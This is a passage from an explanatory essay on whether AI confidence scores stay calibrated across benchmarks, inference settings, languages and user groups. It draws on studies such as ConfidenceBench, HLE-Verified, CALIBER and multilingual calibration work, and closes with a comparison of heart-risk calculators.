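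A score that is miscalibrated for the model can be more useful to people than a calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, before and after practicing with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and the third saw only yes-or-no predictions. When tested later without the AI, only the first group was better calibrated than before. Its calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 because its members gave fewer extreme answers. All three groups became slightly more accurate, with no clear difference between them.

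A teacher might therefore prefer the miscalibrated display. Its numbers would still be inaccurate under Höltgen's account, in which the user's purpose determines which cases count but the scores must match the outcomes in those cases. Students who took the cautious probabilities at face value would underestimate how often the model was right.

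## Does calibration carry over from benchmarks to use?

A correction that shifts or stretches the scores carries over to a new population only if P_D(correct | score = s), the accuracy of answers with a given score, is the same there as in the old one. For example, if answers that score 0.9 were right 80% of the time for doctors, students and group B alike, a developer could measure this in any one group, lower 0.9 to 0.8, and have that score calibrated for all three. Researchers can check whether this condition holds by testing one model on two sets of cases.

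### Distorted photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made an early large comparison of this kind. They trained neural networks to classify photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on clean photographs and on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. The correct label for each photograph stayed the same.

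One method they compared was temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted to clean photographs. Its ECE was low on clean and slightly distorted photographs but rose significantly as the distortion grew. The networks were still much better calibrated with it than with no correction.

A fixed temperature always turns the same raw outputs into the same probabilities, even when the photographs are blurred. Suppose a network chooses between two labels and correctly classifies 90% of the clean photographs it gives a raw score of 0.95. The fitted temperature turns that score into 0.90. If heavy blur cuts accuracy at the same raw score to 60%, the corrected score is still 0.90, which is 30 points too high, compared with 35 before the correction.

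Ensembles did better under heavy distortion. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks that start from different random values. These ensembles had ten networks, although five gave most of the benefit. Averaging lowers the confidence when the networks disagree, so the adjustment can vary from one photograph to the next. Doubling the size of a single network did not help. But even ensembles became less well calibrated as the distortion increased. When Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on handwritten digits on entirely different images, most methods produced high confidence in the wrong answers.

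The image classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels, and the researchers knew exactly how the test photographs differed from the training ones. But people can ask a language model about anything, so no test set can serve as a baseline the way the clean photographs did. Many companies also don't give outsiders access to the model's internal probabilities, so evaluators ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead.

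### One model on two tests

ConfidenceBench, described in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses confidence percentages. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions are all in English, so it doesn't measure differences between languages. A quarter of the questions are about physical scenes, a quarter need precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are nearly unanswerable, such as one about the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

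Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was among the best calibrated of the fifteen models. It answered 76.0% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 0.069, and its confidence was somewhat too low on all four kinds of question. Its Brier score was 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

The same model did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 46%. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested the model on the questions without images, before and after experts corrected faulty questions and answers.

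| Claude Opus 4.6 | ConfidenceBench | Exam, Scale's test | Exam, text only | Exam, text only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.0% | 34.4% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| Calibration error | 6.9% | 46% | 40% | 32% |
| Measure of error | ECE | Root mean square | Root mean square | Root mean square |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0 where adjustable | Model's recommended setting | Model's recommended setting |

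The tests measure calibration error differently. ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, while the exam uses root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. In the first section's example, with gaps of 0.10 on 60% of answers and 0.05 on 40%, ECE is 0.08 and the root-mean-square error is 0.084. The difference can be greater, but the root-mean-square error cannot exceed the square root of ECE over the same bands, because no gap is larger than 1 and so no squared gap is larger than the gap itself. For Claude Opus 4.6 on ConfidenceBench, that limit is √0.069, or about 26%. The error is higher than that even on the corrected exam, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole contrast.

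The prompts differ too. On ConfidenceBench, every question has four options, and the prompt equates 25% confidence with a random guess. Only 24% of the exam's questions are multiple choice, and a random guess at most of the others would almost never be right. The sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's wording varies between attempts, also differed. Two tests of the exam used different settings and somewhat different questions, and their results differ by 6 points, which suggests that such details matter. But nobody has run ConfidenceBench and the exam under one protocol, so we don't know exactly how much of the contrast these details explain.

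A large difference in the relation between score and accuracy remains. A correction fitted to the exam would lower the model's scores sharply. The same correction would worsen calibration on ConfidenceBench, where the scores were already slightly too low.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The exam's organizers chose its questions for difficulty. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models of the time (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). A question went on to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance on average. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter.

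Such a filter can make a calibrated model look overconfident, even if the model is newer than those used for filtering. Suppose a new model gives a score of 0.8 to each of its answers on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. An earlier model has tried the same questions and tends to fail on the ones the new model gets wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model right | 660 | 40 | 700 |
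| Earlier model wrong | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| All questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated over the thousand questions. But if an examiner keeps only the 300 that the earlier model failed, the new model gets 140 of them right, or 47%, and its score is 33 points too high. Recalibrating on those 300 would lower the score to 0.47, which would be 33 points too low for the full thousand.

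The exam's organizers nevertheless treat the calibration error as a failing. They argue that a model with low accuracy should give low confidence, whatever the questions. They are partly right, because a question about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail is recognizably obscure, and a good confidence score should reflect that. There is also some evidence for their view on the leaderboard, where two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. Both models answered the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot by itself explain an error as large as 51%.

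Part of the error, however, comes from faults in the exam. If the official answer to a question is wrong, models that answer correctly will be marked wrong, and the question will pass the filter. Zhai and colleagues had experts check the exam. They judged 668 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. On the text-only questions where the repair changed the question or the official answer, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, and its calibration error fell from 59% to 27%. Over all the text-only questions, its calibration error fell from 40% to 32%, so faults in the exam caused about a fifth of the apparent miscalibration. The unsettled questions may account for more.

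Confidence scores were slightly lower on badly worded questions. When experts repaired faulty questions, the tested models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. But a question gives no sign that its official answer is wrong, so that error can't lower a model's confidence.

### Newer models and changing tests

Calibration on the exam has improved as models have. GPT-4o (2024) answered 2.7% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 89%, and GPT-5 (2025) answered 25.3% correctly with an error of 50%. The error is still large for the most accurate model on Scale's current leaderboard, which gets 54.8% right with an error of 39%. Newer models are also not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models on ConfidenceBench, had the worst Brier score there, 0.367.

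The questions are also becoming less unusual for the best models. The filter selected questions that were hard for the models of 2024, and these needn't be hard for later ones. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% of these right, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. A model that gave 80% confidence to every answer would have been far too confident on the exam in 2025, but Claude Fable 5.2 could do the same on HLE-Diamond and be almost perfectly calibrated.

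The organizers also continually update one version of the test, HLE-Rolling, and the September 2026 release replaced some easy questions with harder ones. A model's calibration error could therefore rise between versions even if the model stayed the same.

Benchmarks may still help someone choose between models. Here are five of the models that researchers have tested on both ConfidenceBench and the exam.

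| Model | ECE on ConfidenceBench | Root-mean-square error on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7% to 7.8%, depending on reasoning effort | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9% | 40% (text only) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.1% | 55% (text only) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.8% | 72% |

The models rank in a similar order on both tests, but the sizes of their errors are very different. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the exam figures come from two research groups. Still, the table suggests that a model's rank may carry over better than what its confidence scores mean. A company could use either test to shortlist models, but a user couldn't learn from either one how often an answer with 80% confidence is right.

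### Training a model to give better scores

Another approach is to train the model to be calibrated, in the hope that it learns to judge its answers in general. *CALIBER* tests this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model gives one confidence score before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. The reward for the first score depends on how close it is to the model's success rate across its attempts at that question, while the reward for the second depends on whether the particular answer is right.

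The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested both on new problems of the same kind and on three other sets. GPQA has graduate-level science questions. SimpleQA, like TriviaQA, asks for short facts. The table shows the larger model's ECE. Where there were two confidence scores, it uses the one given after the answer.

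| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format only | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| Right answers, plus one score before reasoning | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| Right answers, plus scores before and after (CALIBER) | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| Accuracy with CALIBER | 81.7% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 4.9% |

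Training only for correct answers worsened calibration on all four sets. CALIBER improved it on all four, including the three it had not been trained on. The gain carried over fully to GPQA, even though accuracy there was 24 points lower than on mathematics. It carried over only partly to TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, the ECE was still about 0.40, and only 5% of answers were correct. If nearly all the scores were too high, the average confidence would be about 45%.

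The third row shows that a score can be well calibrated in training without that calibration carrying over to other questions. The model's ECE on mathematics is almost as low as CALIBER's, but its AUROC there is 0.508, so its score barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In each column, the ECE is almost exactly the gap between the model's accuracy and 80%. The model seems to have learned the base rate of its training population and given about 80% confidence to every answer. That was close to right for mathematics problems, where its accuracy was 83%, but far too high for SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 5%.

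Two methods with similar calibration on the training population can differ widely on another. One experiment swapped CALIBER's two rewards, so that the score before reasoning was judged on the single answer and the score after it on the share of successful attempts. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER on mathematics (0.024 against 0.028) but a much higher one on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296). A developer who had tested only on mathematics would have slightly preferred the swapped version.

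These results favor training over a fixed correction, because a score that draws on the question and the reasoning can fall when the questions get harder. Each new population still needs to be checked. All three unfamiliar sets consist of tidy questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about calibration when people ask their own questions.

### The same model under different settings

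Calibration can fail even when the questions, the users and the model all stay the same, because companies often change how they run a model after testing it. They may store its numbers with less precision to save memory (quantization) or change the temperature. A temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely answer. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The top answer is the same and just as likely to be right, but a confidence score taken from its probability has risen by 16 percentage points.

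In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect of such changes on conformal prediction, a related method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a score. The developer uses a sample of questions with known answers to choose a cutoff, and the set contains every answer that passes it. Coverage is the share of questions for which the set contains the right answer. With a target of 90%, coverage should be at least 90% on new questions. In the example, a cutoff of 0.15 would include all three answers at first but exclude the third at the lower temperature. If the third answer were right, the set would miss it.

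One study tested eight small language models on four sets of questions, using every combination of three precision levels and four temperatures. In the main comparison, the deployed model ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 90.2% when the cutoff came from those same settings. It averaged 63.9% when the cutoff came from one of the other eleven combinations, and 50.8% when it came from the worst combination for each model.

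The effect depended heavily on the questions. With mismatched settings, coverage averaged 82.7% on a set of common-sense questions, and on a set of commands for mobile phones it stayed within a few points of the target on average. Some mismatches made coverage too high. A developer therefore can't apply one standard allowance for a change of settings.

This study measured coverage, not the calibration of confidence scores, and its models are far smaller than the leading ones. But the arithmetic of temperature applies directly to any score computed from a model's probabilities, and less directly to a percentage that the model writes out, because temperature then affects which number the model produces.

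This shift is the easiest in this section to repair. The company chooses the settings, so it can run its marked questions again after each change and recalibrate without waiting for new users. If it doesn't know which settings will be in use, it can use the most inclusive cutoff found under any of them. In the study, doing this across the twelve combinations restored coverage almost everywhere, but it also made the lists of possible answers longer.

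### From test questions to people

In all these experiments, researchers wrote or selected the questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized study in *Nature Medicine*, shows how much can change when other people ask the questions. The study used ten medical scenarios and 1,298 participants from the general public. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. Participants had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do about it.

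| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this.

The study measured accuracy, not confidence scores, and its models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly. Even so, the study shows why a confidence score needs a definition of what counts as right. A score of 0.95 would have been about right, on average, as the probability that a model working alone would identify a relevant condition, but about 60 percentage points too high as the probability that a user would end up naming one.

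Such a gap could open in two ways, which call for different remedies. A user might leave out an important symptom, so the model answers a different question from the one in the test. Its answers would then be less accurate, and recalibrating on real conversations could correct the scores. Or the model might give the right answer and the user might overlook or reject it. The score would then be accurate for the model's answer, and lowering it could make the user even less likely to accept good advice.

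None of the experiments in this section compared confidence scores with outcomes for questions that people brought from their own lives. A study that did so would take a random sample of real conversations, with the score and settings in use at the time, and have independent experts mark the answers. It would also record what the users concluded. About 350 marked answers would be enough for a single group of users, so getting access to the conversations and finding out what was right would be harder than reaching the sample size. A company rarely learns whether its advice about a rash was correct, unlike a hospital, which usually finds out whether a patient developed sepsis.

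The complaints and ratings that companies receive are a poor substitute for a random sample of answers. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are right, and users send feedback on half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones. The company then hears about 10 wrong answers and 8 right ones, an apparent accuracy of 44%. Recalibrating on that feedback would lower a correct score of 0.80 to 0.44.

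## What does recalibrating to a group of users repair?

Language is the best-measured difference between groups of users, because researchers can translate one set of questions and compare a model's scores across languages. Recalibrating for speakers of one language is the same step as recalibrating to group B, and several recent studies have measured its effect.

### Sixteen African languages and English

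*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested how well confidence scores work in 16 African languages and English. Most of the analysis covers seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya families. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option MMLU questions, professionally translated into each language. The models answered every question four times with the options in different positions, so that a bias toward the first option would average out.

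Grimbly compared three kinds of confidence score: the probability of the answer's letter, a percentage the model writes, and the share of ten sampled answers that agree. Letter probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, while written percentages had 0.71 and 0.54. Letter probabilities and written percentages were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the written percentages were worse, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43.

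The models were also only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, but a smaller share of correct answers does not by itself lower the AUROC. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched, the AUROC gap stayed the same.

### A gap that depends on the comparison

Grimbly then varied the English side of the comparison. The table uses a difficulty score for each English question, based on how often the other models in the study got it wrong.

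| English questions in the comparison | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| All questions, weighted towards hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.048 |
| Only the hardest questions, as many as make accuracy match | +0.024 |
| All questions, compared within ten levels of difficulty | −0.157 |

The AUROC gap almost disappears when the English questions are hard enough to bring English accuracy down to the African level. On a mixed set, a model can get a high AUROC by being confident on easy questions and hesitant on hard ones. Without the easy questions, differences in difficulty help much less in separating right answers from wrong ones. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, as ranked by the errors of 5,226 other models, the AUROC was only 0.54. The calibration gap reverses. The African ECE was 0.19 higher than the English ECE over all questions,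 but 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, many of which the models answered confidently and wrongly.

Comparing the languages at equal difficulty leaves 54% to 91% of the gap, depending on the difficulty score and the weights. English speakers' questions also form many reference classes, and each gives a different gap, so the claim that "scores work worse in Yoruba than in English" is incomplete without specifying which English questions are meant.

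A Yoruba speaker deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how well the score performs on Yoruba questions, regardless of how it performs on English ones. A developer choosing a repair also needs to know what causes the gap between the groups. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) points out that a calibration gap can arise in two ways. One group may have more of the cases that the model misjudges for everyone, or the model may misjudge members of the two groups differently even when they are alike in everything that predicts the outcome. Correcting the scores by type of question could be enough in the first case, but the second requires a correction by group. Comparing the groups' overall figures cannot show which of the two causes is present.

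Grimbly's comparison at equal difficulty also doesn't establish whether the confidence scores are worse in the African languages or the same questions are harder for the models there. The models were less accurate in those languages at almost every level of difficulty, and the AUROC gap was largest where the accuracy gap was largest. Across questions, accuracy in English had a correlation of only 0.35 with accuracy in the African languages, so difficulty in English is a poor guide to difficulty in those languages.

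### What separate recalibration changed

Grimbly applied logistic recalibration to each model in each language, fitting it on half the questions and testing it on the other half. The ECE for African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. A developer who reported only calibration could call the problem nearly solved.

A second measure shows how useful the scores are. Each model answers the African-language questions in order of confidence, starting with the highest. It answers as many as it can without exceeding its error rate over all the English questions, and hands the rest to a person. The models could answer only 7.6% of the questions, and only about 20% even in Swahili, the best of the 16 languages. On the test half, the share was 7.5% both before and after recalibration.

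Suppose a model gets 20% of English questions wrong and answers 1,000 questions in another language as follows.

| Original score | Recalibrated score | Answers | Right | Error rate if the model answers these and all higher-scoring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 400 | 180 | 48% |
| 0.60 | 0.28 | 500 | 140 | 60% |

Recalibration lowers the ECE from 0.315 to zero and the Brier score from 0.318 to 0.216. But a correction that always maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the answers in the same order, so the model can still answer only the 100 questions it is most confident about without exceeding its English error rate. If it ranked its answers perfectly, the 400 right ones would come first, and it could add 100 wrong ones before reaching that limit, so it could answer half the questions. In Grimbly's data, a perfect ranking of the same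 answers would raise the share of questions answered from 7.6% to 50.8%. Low accuracy therefore prevents the model from answering about half the questions, and poor ranking prevents it from answering most of the rest.

In this example, recalibration restores the accuracy of the scores but not of the answers. A user who sees 0.28 instead of 0.60 has a much better idea of how often such answers are right, but the model still answers 40% of the questions correctly.

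Recalibration matters if the system acts on every answer above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, 500 answers pass under the original scores, and 240 of them are wrong. Under the recalibrated scores, 100 pass, and 20 of them are wrong. The system no longer answers 400 of the users' questions, which spares them 220 wrong answers but also withholds 180 correct ones.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives a more extreme case. Fitting one temperature for each model in each language removed most of the calibration error. But for Jais, one of the two models, 98% of the Arabic questions then had scores close to the accuracy of random guessing, so the scores gave a user little help in choosing among the answers.

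Grimbly's models are far smaller than the leading ones, and all the tests were translated from English. Larger models may not close the gap between English and the African languages. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. AUROC rose with accuracy in both cases, so the gap widened.

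### One correction for many languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight models on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU, in 15 languages including English. Llama 3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages. Seven of the eight models were better calibrated in English, and all eight had a higher AUROC in English. Qwen3, whose training text covered 119 languages, had the smallest calibration gap, at under 2 percentage points.

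Zhou and colleagues then compared corrections shared by all languages with corrections chosen for each language. They also tried a different confidence score. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its probabilities normally come from the last one. They calculated the probability each earlier layer would assign to the same answer, and averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last. The table shows results averaged over languages.

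| Correction | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 | 0.64 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| One temperature for all languages | 0.234 | 0.64 | 0.154 | 0.68 |
| One isotonic curve for all languages | 0.202 | 0.63 | 0.092 | 0.68 |
| Layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.73 | 0.114 | 0.68 |
| Layers and isotonic curve for each language | 0.031 | 0.69 | 0.035 | 0.67 |

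Using one temperature for all languages helped Aya, which was overconfident in every language. It did not help Llama 3, which was well calibrated in English but mostly underconfident in other languages, so no single adjustment suited all its users. Taking confidence from earlier layers also made Llama 3's scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which recalibration cannot do within a language. Those layers contained information about which answers were right that was missing from the final probabilities. Aya's ranking hardly changed, so the method does not always recover such information.

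Translation can also change the ranking. When Grimbly machine-translated the African questions into English, the smaller models' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and their AUROC by 0.06. At equal difficulty, translation closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap.

A correction can also carry over to languages it was not fitted on. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) divided eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance. They fitted corrections on mathematics problems in one group and tested them in the other. They fitted the corrections to whether two sampled answers agreed, without checking whether either was right. The average ECE was 0.135 for the original token probabilities, 0.081 after recalibration, and 0.076 with a new score learned from the model's internal state. The languages included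 Arabic, Russian and Indonesian, but none as poorly represented in training text as most of Grimbly's. A developer with no marked answers in a language could start from a correction like this, but would need some to find out whether it works there.

### Correcting one group at another's expense

A correction for one group can worsen the scores for another that overlaps it. Suppose the developer in the example of the thousand answers lowers group B's scores to 0.65 and leaves group A's at 0.80. Of the 500 non-medical questions, 200 come from group B, so the average score for non-medical questions falls from 0.80 to 0.74. But 90% of those answers are right, so the average goes from 10 points too low to 16 points too low. The scores for medical questions improve, because their average also falls to 0.74 and 70% of those answers are right. Over all thousand answers, the scores were right on average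 before the correction and are now 6 points too low.

None of the language studies tested overlapping groups in this way. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on questions without answer options. They took Llama 3's confidence from the single layer that worked best across all languages. On school mathematics, the average ECE in the other languages fell from 0.384 to 0.251, but in English it rose from 0.148 to 0.176. On factual questions, the other languages improved by less than 2 points and English worsened by more than 9. English and the other languages don't overlap, but the experiment shows that a correction chosen for its average effect can harm one group. Multicalibration guards against both problems for the groups it is given.

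### Dialect, education, age and patient groups

There is much less evidence on calibration for groups not defined by language, and some of it contradicts the expectation that less-represented groups get less reliable scores. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option in a list, would be worse calibrated on text in Indian English. Jev's calibration error on that text was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks. The other 21 models all had errors of at least 0.181 on the Indian English text. A test of 266 items in one dialect is too small to show that dialect speakers generally get reliable scores, but it does show that developers have to measure the gap instead of assuming it.

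Other work on dialects measures only accuracy. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), models solved an average of 70.0% of problems in standard Arabic, 70.8% in the Emirati dialect and 55.3% in the Moroccan one. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found a small loss of accuracy in a less prestigious Arabic dialect. An accuracy gap doesn't imply a calibration gap, because a confidence score that fell by the same 15 points as accuracy would still match it on average.

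The same limit applies to education. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that three models performed worse for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The researchers measured accuracy, truthfulness and refusals, not confidence.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) had models play people of different ages. Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave lower confidence when playing people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than when playing people in between. This is evidence about the models' stereotypes, not about whether the scores are calibrated for older people's own questions.

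Researchers have measured calibration directly for patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes score that was miscalibrated by race. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, the actual rate was about 0.5% for White people and 1.6% for Asian people. A clinic that screened everyone above 1% would test too many White patients and too few Asian ones. Adding race to the model can typically correct this. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that removing demographic information from what a model learns can create such errors, making predictions overconfident for the group with the lower base rate and underconfident for the other.

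Language models can respond to a patient's identity even when it is irrelevant to the answer. *Calibrated?* (2026) added references to sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Most models became less accurate, and calibration worsened even where accuracy changed little. In one comparison, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 3 points while its confidence hardly changed. Recalibrating separately for the affected patients could correct the average confidence score, but the model would still make the extra mistakes.

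### One threshold for everyone

Many systems answer only when the confidence score passes a threshold and send everything else to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this practice on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts. Raising the threshold increased average accuracy on all five, but it helped some groups much more than others. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, declining half the cases raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 75% on its worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst.

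On a task about hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model's most confident answers in that group were the most likely to be wrong. This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue. For example, a model may learn to recognise fluid around the lungs by the chest tubes used to treat it, and then confidently miss the condition in untreated patients. Jones and colleagues found that training models to similar accuracy across groups before applying a threshold let abstention help every group, but this method requires knowing the groups during training.

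Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested current commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each service sorted 1,000 voice assistant requests in each of 51 languages into 59 types. The system handled a request automatically if its confidence score was at least 0.9. When someone asked for the time, the OpenAI model chose the right type in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its scores were 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer.

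Among requests that a service sorted correctly in both English and another language, it handled the English version more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The OpenAI model handled 59% of all English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. This gap did not show up in its ECE, which was 0.040 in English and between 0.022 and 0.057 across the languages, with no detectable difference from English in any of them.

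If a system's accuracy differs between two groups, scores calibrated within each group will treat the groups unequally at some threshold. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that a system handles equal shares of two groups at every threshold only if the scores are independent of group membership. Calibrated scores cannot meet that condition when accuracies differ, because each group's scores must average to its accuracy. In the example of the thousand answers, a threshold of 0.80 originally let every answer through. After recalibration by group, it lets through all of group A's answers, which score 0.90, and none of group B's, which score 0.65. Recalibration created this gap in service, but it also protected group B from 140 wrong answers.

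Differences in accuracy don't explain the whole gap that Yao and colleagues measured. When they reweighted the results as if 75% of answers were right in every language, English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points. Setting a separate threshold for each language, so that about 5% of handled requests would be wrong, didn't remove the lead either. The share of requests that the services handled was still 17.3 to 18.9 points higher in English than in the average other language. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the general reason: a group with more errors has to receive fewer answers if every group has the same error limit.

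Translating the requests into English first did more, cutting the gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points and the lead under separate thresholds to between 6.7 and 13.7. The requests had been translated from English, which might make them unusually easy to translate back, but the reduction held among the translations that least resembled the English originals.

Whether a low score disadvantages a user depends on what happens to the questions the system passes on. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated a system that sends the least confident half of a small model's questions to a larger, more accurate one. They used three pairs of models and three tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The share sent on differed between languages by up to 30 points. English questions were sent on least often in five of the nine combinations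 of model pair and test, and on average 44% of them went to the larger model. Sending on the same share from every language raised English accuracy by 1.35 points and lowered accuracy in the other languages by 0.3 to 0.6. It made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations.

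## Can two recalibrated scores both be right? Heart-risk calculators

Heart-risk calculators are a fair comparison for AI confidence scores because both give probabilities that researchers can check only by counting outcomes in a population, and people act on both when the number passes a threshold. They differ in that treatment can prevent a predicted heart attack, while nothing a user does can make an AI's wrong answer correct.

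US doctors have used two sets of equations to estimate the chance that someone without heart disease will have a heart attack or stroke, or die of coronary disease, within ten years. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013, and the American Heart Association published a successor, PREVENT, in 2023. PREVENT is a new model rather than a correction applied to the old scores. It ranks patients about as well as the older equations, so the practical difference is mostly in how high the scores are.

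### Two calculators, two averages

The Pooled Cohort Equations came from five community studies with 24,626 participants. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients*, a study of US veterans, dates those studies from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Smoking habits and cholesterol levels have changed since then, and more people take blood pressure drugs. Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023) warn in *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* that these changes can make the equations overestimate risk today. The PREVENT equations use newer records from more than 3 million adults. They add kidney function and current use of statins, which lower cholesterol, and drop race.

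Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, applied both calculators to a national survey of adults aged 40 to 75. The average ten-year risk was 8.0% with the Pooled Cohort Equations and 4.3% with PREVENT. Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, obtained averages of 9.0% and 4.6%, respectively, for ages 40 to 79.

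In *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested which level was right by following 559,241 members of Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Southern California, from 2009 to 2019. None had diabetes or took statins at the start, and 10,695 later had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease. The C statistic in the table extends AUROC to events that happen over time. The ranges cover different groups by sex and race.

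| | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| C statistic | 0.741 | 0.741 and 0.743 |
| Predicted events divided by observed events | 1.80 to 2.18 | 0.85 to 1.36 |
| Calibration slope | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.69 to 1.27 |

The older equations predicted about twice as many events as occurred, so replacing them with PREVENT corrected an error for this population. This is consistent with the first of the four views.

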